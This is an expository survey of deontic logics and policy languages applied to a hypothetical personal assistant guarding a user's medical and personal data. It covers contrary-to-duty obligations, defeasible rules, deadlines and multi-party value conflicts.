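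Once the assistant has leaked the list, it needs an instruction to act on. It knows O(t/d) and d, so it should conclude Ot, a plain duty to send the notice. But van der Torre and Tan (2000) point out in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* that allowing this step, called factual detachment, immediately brings the contradictions back, using Forrester's gentle murderer as their example. With Ana's encryption rule, the assistant would again get both O¬d and Oc, which conflict because an encrypted leak is still a leak.

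One way to avoid this is to leave the duty conditional and consider everything the assistant can no longer change. The leak has happened, so the assistant looks for the best worlds that contain it. But if Ana is also abroad, the assistant needs to know what it should do given both facts. O(t/d) doesn't settle this, because Ana might be at home in all the best worlds with a leak.

Logicians call the missing step strengthening the antecedent. Van der Torre and Tan want to keep it, because otherwise "Smith should not kill Jones" would not imply that he should not kill Jones in the morning. But it causes trouble when combined with weakening, the step from a duty to its logical consequences:

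1. O(¬d/⊤): the assistant must not leak the list.
2. O(¬c/⊤): so it must not leak the list in encrypted form (weakening).
3. O(¬c/d): so, given a leak, it must not encrypt it (strengthening).
4. O(c/d): but given a leak, it must encrypt it (Ana's rule).

Van der Torre and Tan's solution is to fix the order of the steps. A proof may add circumstances to a duty, as long as the duty can still be fulfilled in them, and may weaken the duty only afterwards. This blocks step 3, but the assistant can still conclude that rule 1 applies while Ana is abroad. However, *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) lists factual detachment as a weakness of logics that rank worlds.

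### An emergency, step by step

Defeasible deontic logic starts from rules instead of worlds. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make a simulated robot obey laws, and describes a theory as facts, rules and a priority relation between rules. A strict rule, written with →, always gives its conclusion when its conditions hold. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, can be overridden by a stronger conflicting rule whose conditions also hold. A subscript O on the arrow marks the conclusion as an obligation, and a subscript P marks it as a permission. Rule 5, ⇒P s, records Ana's decision to let colleagues see her free hours as a separate entry, which standard deontic logic could not do.

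Suppose Ana is unconscious and an ambulance crew asks for her list. Let u stand for "Ana has not consented". Rule 1 applies to every possible recipient, and r1 is the version for the ambulance crew:

- **Facts:** e, u
- **r1:** u ⇒O ¬g (without her consent, the assistant must not give the crew the list)
- **r4:** e ⇒O g (in an emergency, it must)
- **Priority:** r4 > r1

The assistant can now test whether it has the duty Og:

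1. It looks for a rule that concludes Og and finds r4. The condition e is a fact, so r4 applies.
2. It looks for rules that conclude the opposite and finds r1. The condition u is also a fact, so r1 applies too.
3. It compares the two rules. Since r4 > r1, r4 defeats r1.
4. No other rule stands in the way, so the assistant concludes Og and hands over the list.

If the assistant tests O¬g in the same way, the test fails at the third step because r1 is not stronger than r4. Without the priority, both tests would fail and the assistant would have no duty either way. Standard deontic logic would make everything obligatory here, so having no duty is an improvement, but the ambulance crew still could not be sure of getting the list.

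If there is no emergency, r4 does not apply and the assistant concludes O¬g. If it then learns of an emergency, it withdraws that conclusion. This cannot happen in standard deontic logic, where extra premises never remove a conclusion. The emergency does not affect the versions of rule 1 for the gym and the insurer, so only the crew gets the list.

### "Not this, failing which that"

For broken duties, defeasible deontic logic has a compensation operator, ⊗. Rules 1 and 2 can become a single rule:

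⇒O ¬d ⊗ t

The rule means "do not leak the list, but if you do, tell Ana the same day". At first, only the duty not to leak the list (O¬d) is in force. If the assistant leaks the list (d), it has broken that duty, and the duty to tell Ana the same day (Ot) also comes into force. The chain can be longer, for example with a duty to tell her within a week if the assistant misses the first deadline.

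Rule 3 becomes ¬d ⇒O ¬t. After a leak, its condition ¬d is false, so the rule does not apply. Standard deontic logic derived O¬t from the duty not to leak, but a defeasible rule needs its condition to be true, not merely obligatory, so O¬t no longer follows and the contradiction with Ot disappears. The broken duty O¬d stays on record next to Ot, so anyone checking the log can see why the assistant sent the notice.

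The choice between ⊗ and an ordinary rule matters in an emergency. Suppose r1 ends in "¬g ⊗ t". When r4 defeats r1, giving the list to the crew breaks no duty, so there is nothing to compensate for and Ana isn't notified. Under the ordinary rule d ⇒O t, she would be, because that rule depends only on whether the list went out without her consent. If Ana wants to hear about emergencies as well as leaks, her assistant should store rule 2 as an ordinary rule.

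### Rules that turn facts into duties

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats a norm as a pair (d, t), meaning that the input d produces the duty t. The pair is not a formula, so it is neither true nor false, and this avoids Jørgensen's dilemma about a logic of norms. The statement that Ana's pairs produce a certain duty from certain facts, however, can be true or false.

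Ana's first four rules are (⊤, ¬d), (d, t), (¬d, ¬t) and (e, g). In the simplest version of the logic, the assistant takes the facts and everything they imply, finds the rules whose first part is among them, and collects the second parts with their consequences. After a leak, it gets ¬d and t, but not ¬t, because ¬d is a duty and not a fact.

However, it also gets ¬d ∧ t, the false alarm that Ana wanted to prevent. Constrained versions solve this by setting aside as few pairs as possible to make the output fit the facts. After a leak, the assistant sets aside (⊤, ¬d) and keeps the duty to send the notice. In the emergency, it could restore consistency by setting aside either rule 1 or rule 4, so it needs a priority here too. Engesser and Ciabattoni say that these logics handle factual detachment naturally but work poorly for dilemmas and for norms whose conditions concern beliefs.

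### Norms as constraints in a program

A programmer can also write the rules in answer set programming. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* turns every norm into a constraint that rejects unacceptable worlds. A constraint cannot add facts to a world, so a duty to report a leak never leads the program to infer that the assistant has reported it.

Ana's rule 2 becomes a constraint that rules out any world with a leak and no notice. If rule 1 ruled out every leak, no acceptable world would remain once a leak happened. The paper therefore switches off a constraint once the facts violate it. Given Ana's first three rules and a leak, the program would find one acceptable world, in which the assistant sends the notice.

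Switching off the constraint works less well when someone can still end the violation. In one of the paper's examples, there ought to be no dog, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. If there is a dog, the program accepts the world with a dog and a sign. But the owner presumably still ought to find the dog another home, and the program no longer includes that duty.

The paper treats exceptions in the same way. Its example is a rule against eating with one's fingers, which does not apply when the host serves asparagus. For Ana, a leak is wrong but an emergency disclosure is not, so a program that switches off rule 1 in both cases needs another way to tell them apart. A programmer could label breaches and exceptions separately by using the paper's method of naming constraints and listing the events that switch each one off.

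Permissions are also a problem, because the paper translates "p is permitted" into a constraint against worlds in which p is definitely false. Rule 5 would therefore exclude any world in which the assistant definitely doesn't show Ana's free hours, though she only said that it *may* show them.

### Where the priorities come from

The emergency proof took the priority r4 > r1 as given. Lawyers traditionally rank rules by three principles: a rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. The third principle is enough to justify r4 > r1, since rule 4 covers a special case of rule 1. The first puts data protection law above Ana's own instructions.

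The principles can also conflict. Suppose Ana says in January that a particular insurer must never get her pulse readings, and in June that the assistant may send them to any company that offers a discount. The January rule is more specific and the June rule is later. If that insurer offers a discount, the assistant needs a ranking of the two principles to decide whether to send her readings.

Ana's values could settle some of these conflicts. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) proposes that software use people's values to resolve conflicts between norms automatically. Kayal's earlier work, *Normative Social Applications* (2017), deals with location sharing within families, where a parent's wish to know where a child is can easily conflict with the child's privacy.

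With this method, Ana might label rule 1 "privacy" and rule 4 "health", and rank health above privacy. The assistant would then derive r4 > r1 from the labels. Ranking values is much less work for her than ranking rules, because fifty rules contain 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and she probably has fewer than ten values.

But a ranking of values settles every conflict between the same two values in the same way. If Ana adds a rule that the assistant must help trainers plan safe sessions and labels it "health", the new rule will defeat rule 1, and her trainer will get the whole medication list, as he did when the assistant worked only from an ordering of her values. She could prevent this by using the ranking as a default and changing the priority for particular pairs of rules. Some rules also serve more than one value. Rule 2, for example, serves both honesty and privacy, so the assistant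 would have to decide which label counts.

*Deriving norms from actions, values, and context* (Tielman, Jonker and Van Riemsdijk, 2019) presents a framework that derives the norms themselves from a user's actions, values and current context. The trainer's request and the ambulance crew's request could then lead to different norms, provided that the assistant describes the two contexts correctly.

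In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) give people a larger part in the decision. They argue that choosing one value over another, such as safety over autonomy, calls for ethical judgement. Ana could make such judgements when she reviews her rules, since she won't be able to answer questions during the emergency. When several people have a stake in the outcome, researchers also use formal argumentation to compare arguments for and against a duty.

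### Duties without rules

An assistant could avoid priorities between rules by evaluating outcomes directly, as in the Deontic Action Model Logic that Cignarale (2026) presents in *From Actions to Obligations*. Each possible world has a number for how desirable it is. For each available action, the agent averages the numbers of the worlds it would consider possible afterwards. It ought to perform the action with the highest average.

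Cignarale uses the Miners' Puzzle to illustrate the problem. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, but nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Rescuers can block one shaft, which saves everyone if they choose correctly and kills everyone if they don't. If they block neither, one miner dies. If the number of survivors measures desirability, blocking either shaft scores an average of 5 and blocking neither scores 9. The rescuers ought to block neither, even though they know blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

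Ana's assistant faces a similar choice when a caller claims to be from an ambulance crew but may be a fraudster. The numbers below are invented, and the caller is equally likely to be genuine or a fraudster.

| What the assistant sends | Real crew | Fraudster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the medicines that are dangerous in emergency treatment | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

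The third action is best on average, though not in either case. None of Ana's rules mentions it, so an assistant that only compared rules 1 and 4 might never consider it. The numbers also give information about amounts, which a ranking of values lacks.

However, someone has to choose the numbers, which is much harder than ranking two rules. Cignarale assumes that all agents agree on them and leaves individual differences to later work, although these differences are the reason for giving Ana her own assistant. The logic also treats all possibilities as equally likely and leaves the choice open when two actions tie. Most importantly, no action is forbidden outright. Selling Ana's medication list becomes a duty if a world in which the assistant sells it and pays her rent with the money has a high enough number.

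### An emergency that may not be real

Engesser and Ciabattoni keep the rules but let them depend on what the agent believes. The word "doxastic" in their title means "concerning belief". In their example, a self-driving car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, unless there is a cyclist on that side. If the car is unsure whether there is a cyclist, it may move right under the rule "do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist", but not under the rule "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist".

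Rule 4 has the same ambiguity. If it applies whenever the assistant can't rule out an emergency, a fraudster can get the list with any story the assistant can't disprove. If it applies only when the assistant believes there is an emergency, a real crew may have to wait.

When an agent cannot follow all its rules, Engesser and Ciabattoni give each rule a weight and have the agent choose the action whose broken rules have the lowest total weight, assuming the worst about anything it doesn't know. Suppose rule 1 has weight 5, and rule 4 has weight 10 and applies if there really is an emergency. Sending the list to the unknown caller breaks rule 1, for a total of 5. Withholding it breaks rule 4 in the worst case, for a total of 10, so the assistant sends it. The decision reverses if rule 4 instead applies only when the assistant believes there is an emergency, and it has no such belief, because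 withholding the list then breaks neither rule.

Weights work well for broken duties. If the assistant has already leaked the list, concealing the leak always carries a larger total penalty than reporting it, whatever positive weights the two rules have, because concealment breaks a second rule. Weights are less reliable as priorities, since they add up. Three minor rules of weight 2 together outweigh rule 1, so the assistant would leak the list to avoid breaking all three. The robot that added up Alice's preferences had the same problem. With weights, rule 1 also counts as broken in a real emergency, whereas defeasible deontic logic treats it as overridden.

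Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that if an agent's rules depend only on its own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct, then the action that looks best to the agent is the best one. Existing optimisation software can then find that action. A designer can meet the first condition by writing the rules carefully, but whether the agent's beliefs are correct depends partly on things the designer doesn't control, such as a fraudster trying to deceive it.

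### Defeasible rules in a robot

Waldner and colleagues tested a program that had to establish the facts for itself. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. The rules banned the cube from the centre cell, but a green sign permitted it to enter, and this permission had priority over the ban. Under a compensation rule, a cube that entered the centre in breach of the ban had to leave it.

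The researchers compared three ways of using the rules, with 400 runs each. The last two columns show the results of the same runs under two readings of the ban on the centre cell.

| How the robot treated a forbidden move | Reached the goal | Kept to the ban, counting the whole cube | Kept to the ban, counting only the cube's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
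| Treated a breach as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Ruled the move out | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

Penalizing breaches resembles using Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights, and here it preserved most of the robot's success but led to many more breaches. Ruling the move out seems the better model for a leak of medical data, which the assistant can't take back.

Most of the remaining breaches came from factual errors. The robot estimated the cube's position from camera images and predicted where each push would leave it, and it obeyed the full set of laws in 64.7% of runs. Giving it the true positions raised this to 93%. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube instead raised it to 88.7%.

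The compensation rule was also affected. It required the robot to leave the centre 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly concluded it had leaked Ana's list would send her a false alarm, even though it was following rule 2 correctly given what it believed.

The rules were easy to change and quick to apply. In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule during each run that withdrew the green sign's permission. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs. In 112 of these it had been there with permission until the change, and in the other 40 it was already breaking the ban or had only just entered. The robot had moved it out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. Ana's assistant would face a similar task if she withdrew her consent after the gym had received her data, though it could not directly remove the data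 from the gym's computers. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan a movement, and a log recorded which rule applied and on what facts.

The robot that ruled out forbidden moves kept to the ban in 94.8% of runs if "in the centre cell" refers to the cube's midpoint, but in only 65.5% if it refers to any part of the cube. This difference in definition, not perception, explains the gap between the last two columns of the table. Waldner and colleagues want lawmakers to supply each rule with the measure they had in mind when they drafted it. Ana's rule 1 needs one too, because priority and compensation operators can't be used to decide whether her assistant has "passed on the medication list" if it tells the trainer about a single medicine.

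## A deontic logic for personal data

Ana's second rule requires her assistant to report a leak the same day. In the formulas so far, that deadline is only part of what t means, since t stands for the whole statement "the assistant tells Ana, on the same day, that it has passed on the list". A program cannot determine from t how many hours it has left or when it is too late. Many privacy rules have similar time limits, such as those for deleting data or giving notice.

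*Obligations with deadlines and maintained interdictions in privacy regulation frameworks* (Piolle and Demazeau, 2008) introduces a logic for such rules, called Deontic Logic for Privacy (DLP). DLP combines the obligation operator of standard deontic logic (SDL) with a logic of time, and its basic statements are all about personal data. Piolle and Demazeau intended it for software agents, including personal assistants that look after their users' data, so it is the closest historical match to what Ana's assistant needs.

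### What the logic can describe

DLP describes dealings between a service agent, such as the gym's, and a user agent, such as Ana's assistant. The service agent runs "processes" that use personal data, for example an analysis of members' visits. Three groups of predicates describe what happens:

| Group | What the predicates describe |
|---|---|
| Informing | The service agent tells the user agent what kind of process it plans, who may receive the data, how long it will keep them, or whom to contact about changes and deletion |
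| Acting | The service agent requests data, asks for consent, performs the process, or updates, forgets or forwards data. The user agent consents, sends data, or requests an update or deletion |
| Recording | Who owns a piece of data, what type it is, who is responsible for the process, who may receive the data and for how long the service may keep them |

Statements are true or false at a particular time, so an agent can use them to record past events and plan. DLP has no quantifiers such as "for all", and a complete statement like "the gym forgets Ana's phone number" works like a single letter, such as p, in SDL.

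The types of data and process come from the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard for publishing privacy policies in machine-readable form. They cover the gym's dealings with Ana fairly well but include none for a medical emergency or for a message from an assistant to its user. Ana's rules 2 and 4 therefore need extra vocabulary.

### Histories and dates

SDL compares the actual world with ideal worlds, whereas DLP compares instants. An instant is a particular date in a particular history. A date is a point in time, such as three o'clock on Tuesday, and a history is a complete course of events. Op is true at an instant if p is true at all the instants that are ideal relative to it.

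Suppose the assistant leaks Ana's list at three o'clock. At four o'clock, rule 1 still forbids passing on the list, so no ideal four o'clock instant contains a leak. But an ideal instant can belong to a history in which the assistant leaked the list an hour earlier. The logic can therefore describe what the assistant should do now, given what it has already done, without treating the whole history as a failure. Piolle and Demazeau compare instants instead of whole histories because this shows more precisely when an agent breaks a norm.

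The definition doesn't require an ideal instant to have the same date as the actual one, so a designer who wants to compare four o'clock only with four o'clock has to add that condition.

### Why a deadline needs its own operator

Suppose Ana leaves her gym at two in the afternoon, and the gym must delete her data before six. Let p stand for "the gym deletes Ana's data" and δ for "it is six o'clock today". Each time step is one hour.

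The obvious translations into SDL and temporal logic don't work:

- **O(later p)** requires the gym to delete the data at some later time. The gym can always say that it will do so tomorrow. The agent that Xu and colleagues verified has a similar gap, because their formula requires it to answer every GPS request "eventually".
- **Op in every hour before six** requires the gym to delete the data again and again.
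- **O(now or later, p while δ is still ahead)** requires deletion before six, but only as a duty that exists at two o'clock. Each instant has its own ideal instants, so at three o'clock the gym's agent might find no duty at all.

The third formula has the right content and only needs to stay in force. Piolle and Demazeau define the obligation to make p true before δ as follows:

Ob(p, δ) = date(δ) ∧ later(δ) ∧ [O(now-or-later(p ∧ later(δ))) until (p ∨ δ)]

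The first part, date(δ), means that δ is true at exactly one moment. The second puts that moment in the future. The third means that the duty to delete the data lasts until the gym has deleted them or the deadline arrives. "A until B" is true if B is true now, or if A is true from now until B becomes true.

| Time | If the gym deletes the data at 4 pm | If the gym never deletes the data |
|---|---|---|
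| 2 pm | Duty in force | Duty in force |
| 3 pm | Duty in force | Duty in force |
| 4 pm | Duty met | Duty in force |
| 5 pm | No duty | Duty in force, last chance |
| 6 pm | No duty | Violation, and the duty ends |
| 7 pm | No duty | No duty, but the violation is on record |

Deleting the data at six o'clock exactly is too late, because the duty requires deletion strictly before δ.

Under this definition, Ob(p, δ) is true whenever p is true, for any future date δ, because "A until B" is true whenever B is true now. In the hour when the gym sells Ana's data, the definition therefore implies that the gym ought to sell them by tomorrow, even if no rule requires this. This false duty is already met when it appears, so it never leads to a violation. But an agent that lists its duties or explains them to Ana would have to leave it out.

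### Eight requirements

Piolle and Demazeau did not start from this formula. They first set out eight requirements for an obligation with a deadline, then compared three existing proposals with them:

1. A deadline is a date that occurs exactly once.
2. The deadline is in the future, since an agent cannot plan for one that has passed.
3. Whatever is true in every case is obligatory by any deadline, as tautologies are in SDL.
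4. A contradiction is never obligatory.
5. A broken duty ends at the deadline.
6. A violation is an event at one moment, not a lasting state.
7. The duty carries over from one time step to the next until the agent meets it or the deadline arrives. They call this propagation.
8. A duty to do something by one date implies a duty to do it by any later date. They call this monotony.

An earlier proposal by Frank Dignum and colleagues defined such duties through violations, without a real deontic operator. An agent could derive a duty whenever its behaviour happened to fit one, which Piolle and Demazeau thought unsuitable for agents meant to be guided by norms. Another proposal, by Julien Brunel and colleagues, met more of the requirements but counted delays in a way that DLP's language could not express directly. Piolle and Demazeau therefore adapted Robert Demolombe's proposal, which keeps a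 duty in force until the agent meets it or runs out of time, and added dates that occur only once. Their definition still lets an agent derive a duty from behaviour that happens to fit, but only for the single hour in which p is true.

The result satisfies the first seven requirements and a weaker version of the eighth. If the gym has to delete Ana's data by Friday, this implies a duty to delete them by the following Monday only if the gym meets the Friday deadline. Piolle and Demazeau see this as an advantage. If the Monday duty always followed, a gym that never deleted the data would break the Friday duty, the Monday duty and so on, so a single failure would count as many violations.

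The fifth requirement is harder to accept for privacy. A gym that misses the deadline for deleting Ana's data no longer has a duty under that rule to delete them, although she probably wants them deleted more than ever. Piolle and Demazeau call the choice philosophical and open to debate, and allow a separate rule to create a new duty after the breach. Whoever writes the rules then has to remember to add such a rule for every deadline that still matters after it has passed.

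### A week's notice

DLP also has an operator for a prohibition that lasts until a date:

For(p, δ) = date(δ) ∧ later(δ) ∧ [O¬p until δ]

If the gym must not contact Ana before Friday, calling her on Tuesday breaks the prohibition but doesn't end it, so a second call on Wednesday breaks it again. The implication between dates is reversed here, because a prohibition until Friday implies one until Wednesday.

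Piolle and Demazeau use both operators to translate an invented rule: a service must tell users at least a week in advance what kind of process will use their data. They read it in two ways. As long as the service hasn't told a user, it must not run the process for the next week. And if it plans to run the process, it must tell her in time. Leaving out the conditions that identify the process and the owner of the data, the formulas are:

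1. not informed so far ∧ date(δ) ∧ X¹⁶⁸δ → For(perform, δ)
2. not informed so far ∧ date(δ) ∧ later(δ ∧ X¹⁶⁷perform) → Ob(inform, δ)

Here Xⁿp means that p is true n hours from now. A week has 168 hours, but the second formula uses 167 because the service has to inform the user before δ, which means at least one hour earlier.

Suppose Ana's gym plans to analyse members' visits at noon on Monday 15 June. By the second formula, δ is 1 pm on Monday 8 June, so the gym must tell her by noon that day. If it tells her at noon, the prohibition from the first formula lasts until noon on 15 June, and the analysis can go ahead as planned. If it tells her at 1 pm, it has missed the deadline in the second formula, and the prohibition from the first lasts until 1 pm on 15 June, an hour after the planned analysis.

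The prohibition alone would be enough to judge the gym's behaviour afterwards, but it would not prompt the gym's agent to act. The duty to inform Ana by a certain date lets the agent plan the message. The duty alone, however, would not cover every case. If the gym decides on Wednesday to run the analysis on Friday, the deadline for giving notice has already passed, so the second formula creates no duty, but the first still forbids the analysis.

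The second formula also treats a plan as a fact about the future. Each history in DLP has only one future, so "the gym will run the analysis on 15 June" is true only if the gym runs it then. If the gym misses the deadline for telling Ana but then cancels the analysis, the condition was never true and the gym has broken no duty. That seems right, though the gym's agent can only know this in hindsight.

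### Ana's duty to report a leak

For rule 2, let n stand for "the assistant tells Ana that it has passed on the list", without the words "on the same day". Let m stand for the coming midnight. If the assistant leaks the list at three in the afternoon, midnight is nine hours away, and the rule for that hour is:

d ∧ date(m) ∧ X⁹m → Ob(n, m)

The assistant needs a version of this rule for each hour of the day, or an extra predicate that marks the end of the current day. The letter d must also mean that the leak happens in this hour. If it meant that the assistant has leaked the list at some time, d would stay true after Ana received the notice, and the rule would require another notice every hour.

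If the assistant has not told Ana by midnight, the duty ends, and she might never hear about the leak. A second rule can prevent this:

violOb(n, m) ∧ date(δ) ∧ X¹⁶⁸δ → Ob(n, δ)

Here violOb(n, m) means that the assistant has broken its duty to send the notice before m. The formula is true only at midnight, so the rule applies once and gives the assistant another week. Defeasible deontic logic can use its compensation operator, ⊗, to express the same sequence in one rule. Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider's *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* later presented a single logic that combines conditional duties, deadlines and an operator for repairing a breach.

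Dates solve only some of SDL's problems with broken duties. During the hour of the leak, the assistant ought not to be leaking the list and ought to tell Ana about the leak by midnight, which is still an odd combination. An hour later, the leak is in the past and the ideal instants can include it. But Ana's rule about encrypting any leak still produces a contradiction, because a leak and its encryption happen at the same time.

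### Who has the duty, and who imposed it

The formulas so far use a simplified version of DLP. In the full version, each obligation has two labels, one for the agent that has the duty and one for the normative authority that imposed it. The agent label distinguishes the assistant's duty to report a leak from the gym's duty to delete data. The authority label works like the subscripts in O_Ana and O_law, so the gym's agent can store both Ana's demand to delete her payment record and the tax rule that requires keeping it.

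Whether Ana herself can be such an authority depends on what Piolle and his colleagues count as a source of norms. In the abstract of *Addressing Temporal Aspects of Privacy-Related Norms* (Piolle and Demazeau, 2008), the norms an agent has to know are "applicable laws and other regulations". *Protection de la vie privée* (Le Clainche, Le Métayer et al., 2010), a summary that Piolle co-wrote, also lists contracts and preferences. DLP can therefore represent a user's wishes as a source of norms alongside the law. However, these wishes are about her data, and DLP cannot represent why she has them or which of her values they serve.

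When two rules conflict, the agent follows the one whose source ranks higher. If the law ranks above Ana's preferences, the gym keeps the payment record. Someone has to set this ranking, and if Ana could put herself above the law, her assistant would no longer respect the limits of hard ethics. The ranking also can't settle the ambulance crew's request, because rules 1 and 4 both come from Ana.

Piolle and Demazeau (2010), in *Déléguer la protection des données personnelles à des agents cognitifs*, went on to design the PAw agent, which assists its owner and protects her data. It gathers the applicable norms from several sources and builds a policy for using the data. They say this policy focuses on complying with regulations, so the agent acts on these more than on its user's morals. They mention no trial with users in their summary of the design. In 2008 they had planned a technical evaluation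 that would compare the software with the formal model and with other implementations.

Le Clainche and colleagues gave the user's wishes a larger part in a related project, where agents accept or refuse requests for data on a person's behalf. The user states her wishes in SIMPL, a restricted form of natural language, and the agent considers the type of data, the place and time, and what the service promises about purpose, storage and transfer to others. The researchers specified exactly which sequences of events would count as following her instructions, so that each SIMPL sentence has one meaning. They also built a simulator in which such agents exchanged data on small, cheap computers, and suggested that similar machines could stand at the counters of public offices. The simulator tested the exchange between agents but not how well people can express their wishes in SIMPL.

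### What still needs a person

Piolle and Demazeau say that anyone translating privacy regulations into logic must first interpret them, and not only because computers have trouble with natural language. In their own example, the rule about a week's notice is one sentence, but they needed two formulas to express it, and had to decide that a week means 168 hours and that the "nature" of a process means its type in P3P. A lawyer might disagree with either decision. They suggest tools that restrict the form in which people write rules, which would reduce the ambiguity but leave those decisions to whoever uses the tool.

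DLP also keeps SDL's closure under entailment, so a duty to delete Ana's data by Friday implies a duty to delete or sell them by Friday. In 2008, DLP's list of axioms was unfinished and nobody had established how much computation the logic requires.

Le Clainche and colleagues concluded in 2010 that there was still no satisfactory formal framework for the duties of organisations that process personal data. They wanted one that also covers penalties, compensation, and how contracts change or end. They also argued that the law relied too heavily on checks before processing, such as consent, and proposed stronger checks afterwards. DLP could help with these later checks because it keeps a dated record of what each agent did and which duties it broke. However, people can rarely observe what happens to their data, so Ana's assistant would often lack the facts needed to detect a violation.

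### Policy languages

A program can also store rules about data in a policy language, which has a fixed vocabulary and usually supports much less logical reasoning. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, adopted the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) as a recommendation in 2018. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each rule names an action and the data it concerns, and can name who issued the rule and whom it binds, much as the two labels do in DLP. Constraints add conditions to a rule, such as a purpose or a date.

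Ana's first two rules fit this format well. Rule 1 is a prohibition on distributing the medication list. Rule 2 is its "remedy", ODRL's term for a duty that applies once someone has broken a prohibition. Conflicts between rules are harder to handle. A policy can state that permissions always override prohibitions, that prohibitions always override permissions, or that a conflict makes the whole policy void. Ana needs an exception for ambulance crews, and none of these settings creates one without affecting her other rules. The standard also explains its terms mostly in prose, so two programs could draw different conclusions from the same policy, whereas DLP's models determine exactly what follows from each formula.

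*A Practical Generic Privacy Language*, by Becker, Malkis and Bussard, combines the two approaches in a policy language that has a formal semantics and covers both users' preferences and services' policies. An assistant could use such a language to compare what Ana wants with what a gym promises.

Researchers have proposed adding ODRL policies to the basic access rules of personal data stores such as Solid. The basic rules determine who may read or change a file, while an ODRL policy can also state what the reader may use it for. Esteves argues in a thesis that policy languages are suitable for expressing individual privacy preferences and for logging what services do with the data for later auditing. A store can refuse to hand over a file if the policy doesn't allow the stated purpose, but it can't stop the recipient from using the file for something else afterwards.

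Another policy language, SPECIAL, describes a person's consent and a company's data use in the same terms: the type of data, what the company does with them, the purpose, the recipient, and where and how long the company stores them. A use complies if the consent covers it on every point. If Ana agrees that her gym may keep her attendance record in the EU for 365 days to recommend classes, the gym may not keep it indefinitely or use it for marketing.

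In *A Compliance Mechanism for Planning in Privacy Domain Using Policies*, Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2021) built SPECIAL into an agent that plans how a company moves and analyses personal data between its servers. The agent works out every sequence of steps that would produce the desired analysis. It then checks each plan against the person's consent and parts of the GDPR, and if a plan fails, it explains which obligations are missing. Taheri and colleagues tried it on two simple scenarios.

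SPECIAL treats a duty, such as handling deletion requests, as an attribute of the company's data use and, unlike DLP, has no way to give it a deadline. But it makes a proposed use easy to check in advance. Taheri and colleagues' agent runs this check for the company. Ana's assistant could also run it on the gym's description of its plans before sending any data, though the result would be reliable only if the description is honest.

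## When the values of several people conflict

SPECIAL, the policy language for consent, compares a use of data with one person's consent, but a photograph of Ana and her training partner, Tom, concerns two people. Ana wants everyone at the gym to see it, while Tom would rather keep it from his colleagues, some of whom train there. If both have perfectly loyal assistants, Ana's will post the photograph and Tom's will object, so loyalty doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail. In practice, Ana's wishes prevail because her assistant has the file.

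Similar conflicts arise on social networks. Mosca (2020), in *Value-Aligned and Explainable Agents for Collective Decision Making*, reports that most users have had such a conflict at least once, with consequences ranging from mild embarrassment to losing a job. People who appear in someone else's photograph can usually only remove their name from it or ask for its deletion, and by then others may have seen it. Mosca also cites evidence that people were generally willing to change who could see an item once they knew it caused a problem, and wished they had known earlier. The assistants could therefore prevent many conflicts just by asking before they post.

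If Ana and Tom still disagree, their assistants can add up what each of them values, compare their reasons, or bargain.

### Adding up values

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a "socially intelligent personal agent", which has one primary user but also considers the other people its actions affect. In the paper's example, a student called Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to share his location when away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to reveal Harold's location publicly. Frank's agent can share Frank's location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

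Elessar does not enforce norms such as Harold's ban. It estimates how far each action promotes each person's values, partly from how well the action complies with the norms, and gives each value a weight w. If f is the result of an action for a value, and f* and f⁻ are the best and worst results available, the loss on that value is

w(f* − f)/(f* − f⁻).

The loss is 0 for the best action and w for the worst. The table gives the losses in Times Square, with weights in brackets. It leaves out four values that the agent's choice of action doesn't affect.

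| Who learns the location | Frank's pleasure (2) | Frank's recognition (2) | Frank's security (1) | Harold's privacy (4) | Total loss S | Largest loss R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Only Grace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Telling everyone has the lowest total loss, while telling only Grace has the smallest single loss. To combine the two measures, the agent rescales each so that the best action scores 0 and the worst scores 1, and then calculates

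Q = k × rescaled S + (1 − k) × rescaled R.

Ajmeri and colleagues set k at 0.5, which gives scores of 0.50 for telling everyone, 1.00 for telling common friends and 0.17 for telling only Grace. The agent picks the action with the lowest score, so only Grace hears from Frank. If the lowest scores are too close together, the agent may choose any of the actions with those scores.

The result depends heavily on numbers that someone has to choose. If k is above 0.75, the agent tells everyone, despite Harold's ban. It also tells everyone if Harold's privacy has a weight below 2, and the two options tie if the weight is between 2 and 3. In a real application, users would give their own weights on a fixed scale. Harold's assistant could then protect him by reporting a weight of 4 whether or not he cares that much. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and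 suggest that sanctions could help.

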